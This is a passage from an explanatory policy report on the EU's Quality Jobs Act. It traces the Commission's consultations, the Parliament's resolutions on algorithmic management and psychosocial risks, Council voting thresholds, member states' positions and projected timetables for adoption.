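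The announcement ended a nine-month wait for the first social legislation of von der Leyen's second term, according to a union statement that industriAll Europe published. ETUC wanted the act before the end of 2025, but the Commission scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026.

The Commission presented the roadmap on 4 December 2025 and began consulting on the act the same day. At that point, "act" could mean one law or "a package of initiatives, not all of them legislative" (Agence Europe, *AI at work, health, subcontracting*). In late August 2026, the Commission had still not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026), an update published by the law firm DLA Piper.

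Two weeks after the roadmap came out, the Parliament asked for a law on algorithmic management. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, a week before its deadline, and continued preparing the act. The Commission had promised the act seven months before Romani spoke in Brussels, and no account of the later steps attributes any of them to his speech.

### Two rounds of consultation

The EU's treaties require the Commission to consult unions and employers, known as the social partners, twice before it proposes employment law. It first asks them whether the EU should act and in what direction. If it still wants to go ahead, it asks them about the content of the proposal. They can try to persuade the Commission at either stage, but they can't veto its plans.

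The first round ran until 29 January 2026 and drew replies from 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations at European level. Agence Europe's *Quality jobs* reports that ETUC and BusinessEurope disagreed about the need for new legislation. They also disagreed about whether Europe has a general problem with bad jobs. ETUC said nearly one in five workers had a low-quality job. Pape reports that BusinessEurope considers job quality generally good and much higher than in other parts of the world, and does not want the Commission to create a "negative narrative" about certain types of work.

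The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. It covered AI and algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. On AI, the Commission wanted to make automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protect employees from "excessive monitoring", according to its *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). Pape notes that it also wanted to encourage the use of AI at work, and was considering ways to reduce paperwork and clarify how any new rules would fit with existing ones.

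Those aims could produce very different laws. A law on "automated decisions" would not help the claims handler whose supervisor approves 60 flags in an hour if it covered only decisions that software makes alone. She could ask for a review if it also covered decisions that software supports, as the Platform Work Directive does. "Excessive monitoring" is just as open to interpretation. A rule against it might stop an employer from recording her screen all day but still allow a count of her closed claims, which is enough for the software to set a punishing target.

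The Commission also left open whether its measures would be binding. On the day the second round opened, ETUC said the Commission had chosen the right issues but often listed non-legislative actions among the possible answers. In the statement on industriAll Europe's website, ETUC's general secretary, Esther Lynch, complained that "too often it shies away from the clear and incisive solutions needed". She added that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it".

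Lynch's complaint about guidance is justified where workers have no existing legal right. A Commission leaflet could encourage the insurance company to review the claims handler's score, but the handler could not take the company to court for ignoring the advice. The complaint is weaker where the problem is enforcement, as it mainly is with the existing ban on emotion recognition at work.

### The option to negotiate

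ETUC and the employers could also have tried to write the rules themselves. When the Commission consults them on a proposal, they can tell it they want to negotiate an agreement. They then have nine months, which they can extend only with the Commission's consent. They can carry out an agreement through their national members, or jointly ask the Commission to propose that the Council make it binding across the EU, in which case the Parliament is informed but has no vote.

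They have used the first method for AI before. In 2020, ETUC, BusinessEurope and two other employers' organisations signed a framework agreement on digitalisation that included a section on keeping humans in control of AI. The agreement relied on national unions and employers to carry it out, so a worker could not enforce it directly in court.

They had less success with a binding agreement on telework and the right to disconnect, which would let workers ignore messages outside working hours. Talks collapsed in November 2023. The Commission then held a two-stage consultation, which ended in October 2025, and DLA Piper expects the results to inform the Quality Jobs Act. The Parliament had asked for a law on the right to disconnect in January 2021. Nearly six years later, the Commission had not proposed one, so MEPs' requests for laws on algorithmic management and stress don't guarantee proposals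 either.

The Commission's plan to publish the act 11 weeks after the consultation closed suggests that the social partners did not choose to negotiate this time. Employers would have had most reason to negotiate if they expected the Commission to propose something worse for them than a deal with the unions. BusinessEurope was arguing that no new law was needed, so it had little to gain from negotiating one while guidance was still possible.

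### The Ceulemans report

EMPL members received Estelle Ceulemans's draft report on psychosocial risks fairly well in April, and by early September they had approved a version of it by 41 votes to 12, with four abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers push for worker protections against stress, burnout and harassment* (2026). They asked for a law that would set minimum requirements for preventing or reducing these risks and place binding obligations on employers.

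The committee's version also contained the legal presumption that a worker's health problem is work-related, which employers particularly disliked. On 21 September, employers' organisations issued another joint statement against a new law.

The full Parliament weakened the report before adopting it on 6 October by 413 votes to 210, with 29 abstentions. The final text dropped the presumption and asked the Commission to assess the likely effects before proposing any law (Williams Jimenez, 2026, *Parliament Has Spoken*). MEPs still wanted the Commission and member states to recognise that psychosocial risks can cause occupational diseases, according to The Brussels Times.

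Under the text that MEPs adopted, a worker with depression would probably still have to show that work caused it. Recognising that work can cause depression is much weaker than presuming that it did so in a particular case.

The Commission has until 6 January 2027 to answer, three weeks after it is due to publish the act. It could answer by including a law on psychosocial risks. But it can also justify waiting by saying that it is carrying out the assessment MEPs asked for.

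A more modest route would be to revise two older directives, one on workplaces and one on screens. According to Angene, the Commission is already working on both revisions, which could extend protection to people who work from home and deal more clearly with psychosocial risks. The 1990 screen directive is already relevant to algorithmic management, because its annex bars employers from using software to check the quantity or quality of screen workers' output without their knowledge. An updated version could also require employers to assess whether workers' targets are safe.

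### The last weeks before publication

Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible for employment, hoped the Commission would adopt the act in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. A week later, the expected date was 15 December. Searches found no official reason for the delay, which would still let the Commission keep its promise to present the act in 2026.

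By then, unions were asking the Commission to rework the act, according to Teraz.sk. The Commission had not published a text, so the unions had presumably seen or heard about a draft they disliked. Their request does not show whether they objected to the rules on AI or to something else.

Subcontracting may well have been a larger worry. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and the food industry rallied outside the Commission's headquarters in Brussels. They demanded limits on subcontracting, rules for labour intermediaries and more inspections, according to EFBWW, the European federation of building and woodworkers' unions. The three union federations behind the rally said they would judge the act only on whether it contained a binding and ambitious initiative on subcontracting and labour intermediation. A strong chapter on algorithmic management would therefore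 not satisfy them if the act contained nothing on subcontracting.

Because the unions have many priorities, the Commission can trade one against another. Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reports that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, already feared that the political climate would weaken EU rules on AI at work.

### The votes still needed

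Once the Commission publishes a proposal, the Parliament and the Council each work out a position. They then usually negotiate a compromise and vote on it. Most rules on working conditions, health and safety, and consultation go through this procedure.

A law on algorithmic management should be easier to pass in the Parliament than one on stress. The December 2025 resolution on algorithmic management passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, while 210 MEPs voted against the resolution on psychosocial risks. But both resolutions were only requests, and some MEPs who supported them may oppose a detailed law once companies in their own countries have worked out what it would cost.

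A law would be harder to pass in the Council than in the Parliament. At least 15 of the 27 governments must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's people.

The Platform Work Directive nearly failed for this reason. In February 2024, France, Germany, Greece and Estonia withheld their support from a text that negotiators had already agreed. France and Germany together have about 34% of the EU's population, and Greece and Estonia brought the total to about 36%, just enough to block it. The next month, Greece and Estonia supported the text. France and Germany still did not, but two countries can't form a blocking minority, whatever their population.

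The EU treaties require all 27 governments to agree to any EU law on co-determination, meaning a right for workers to decide certain matters jointly with their employer. This rule would probably cover an EU-wide version of the German works council's veto over monitoring software, but it would not cover a right to be consulted. That may help explain why MEPs asked for consultation, even though the evidence from the German firms better supports a veto.

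The treaties also require unanimity for laws that protect workers when their contracts end. A general law on unfair dismissal would need it, but a rule that a person must make the final decision to dismiss someone probably would not. The Platform Work Directive already requires a person to make the decision to close a worker's account, and governments passed the directive by a qualified majority as a law on working conditions.

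### Where governments stand

Searches found no published government position on the act's rules for AI, and few governments would commit themselves before seeing a draft. Ireland, which chairs the Council's meetings until the end of 2026, has promised only to lead a discussion on how to create and support high-quality jobs, according to Pape. Lithuania takes over in January 2027 and Greece in July, so they will chair most of the early negotiations.

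Belgium, Sweden and Finland have binding rules on psychosocial risks, while Ireland relies on guidance, EPRS notes. An EU law might require little change from Belgian employers but a good deal from Irish ones. Williams Jimenez cites two Commission peer reviews in which some member states considered general safety duties insufficient for these risks. That weakens the employers' argument that the 1989 directive is enough, but it doesn't mean those governments want the EU to write the new rules.

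Countries with strong worker protections of their own sometimes oppose EU employment law because they want to keep their own system. Denmark and Sweden, where unions and employers set wages through collective agreements, voted against the EU's 2022 directive on minimum wages, and Denmark later challenged it in the Court of Justice. The same could happen with AI, since a Swedish union might want stronger rights over management software but still prefer to negotiate them with employers in Sweden.

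The record on platform work is discouraging too. The day before the 2 December 2026 deadline, only three member states had adopted the laws that the directive requires, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Some of the other 24 may just be slow, but governments that haven't applied such rules to couriers after two years may not be eager to extend them to other workers.

### How long it could take

Two recent employment laws give a rough idea of the timetable. The bottom two rows of the table each assume that the Commission publishes the Quality Jobs Act on 15 December 2026 and that the act then moves as fast as one of those laws did.

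| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Deadline for national law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive on minimum wages | October 2020 | October 2022 | November 2024 |
| Platform Work Directive | December 2021 | October 2024 | December 2026 |
| Quality Jobs Act, at the speed of the minimum wage directive | December 2026 | December 2028 | January 2031 |
| Quality Jobs Act, at the speed of the Platform Work Directive | December 2026 | October 2029 | December 2031 |

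Of the last two rows, only the faster speed would let the MEPs who asked for the law vote on it before Europeans elect a new Parliament in June 2029. At the slower speed, the final vote would fall to their successors, who might have less interest in the law.

The EU can move much faster when governments and MEPs agree. It took eight months to postpone the AI Act's duties for systems that manage workers. But that change gave companies more time, and a deadline was approaching. A law creating new duties for employers has no such deadline, and opponents can gain by drawing out the negotiations.

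If the Commission splits the act into several directives, the rules on algorithmic management could move ahead without a deal on subcontracting. But governments that dislike those rules could also let that directive stall while passing the rest. With a single directive, these governments would have to bargain over the AI rules to get the parts they wanted.
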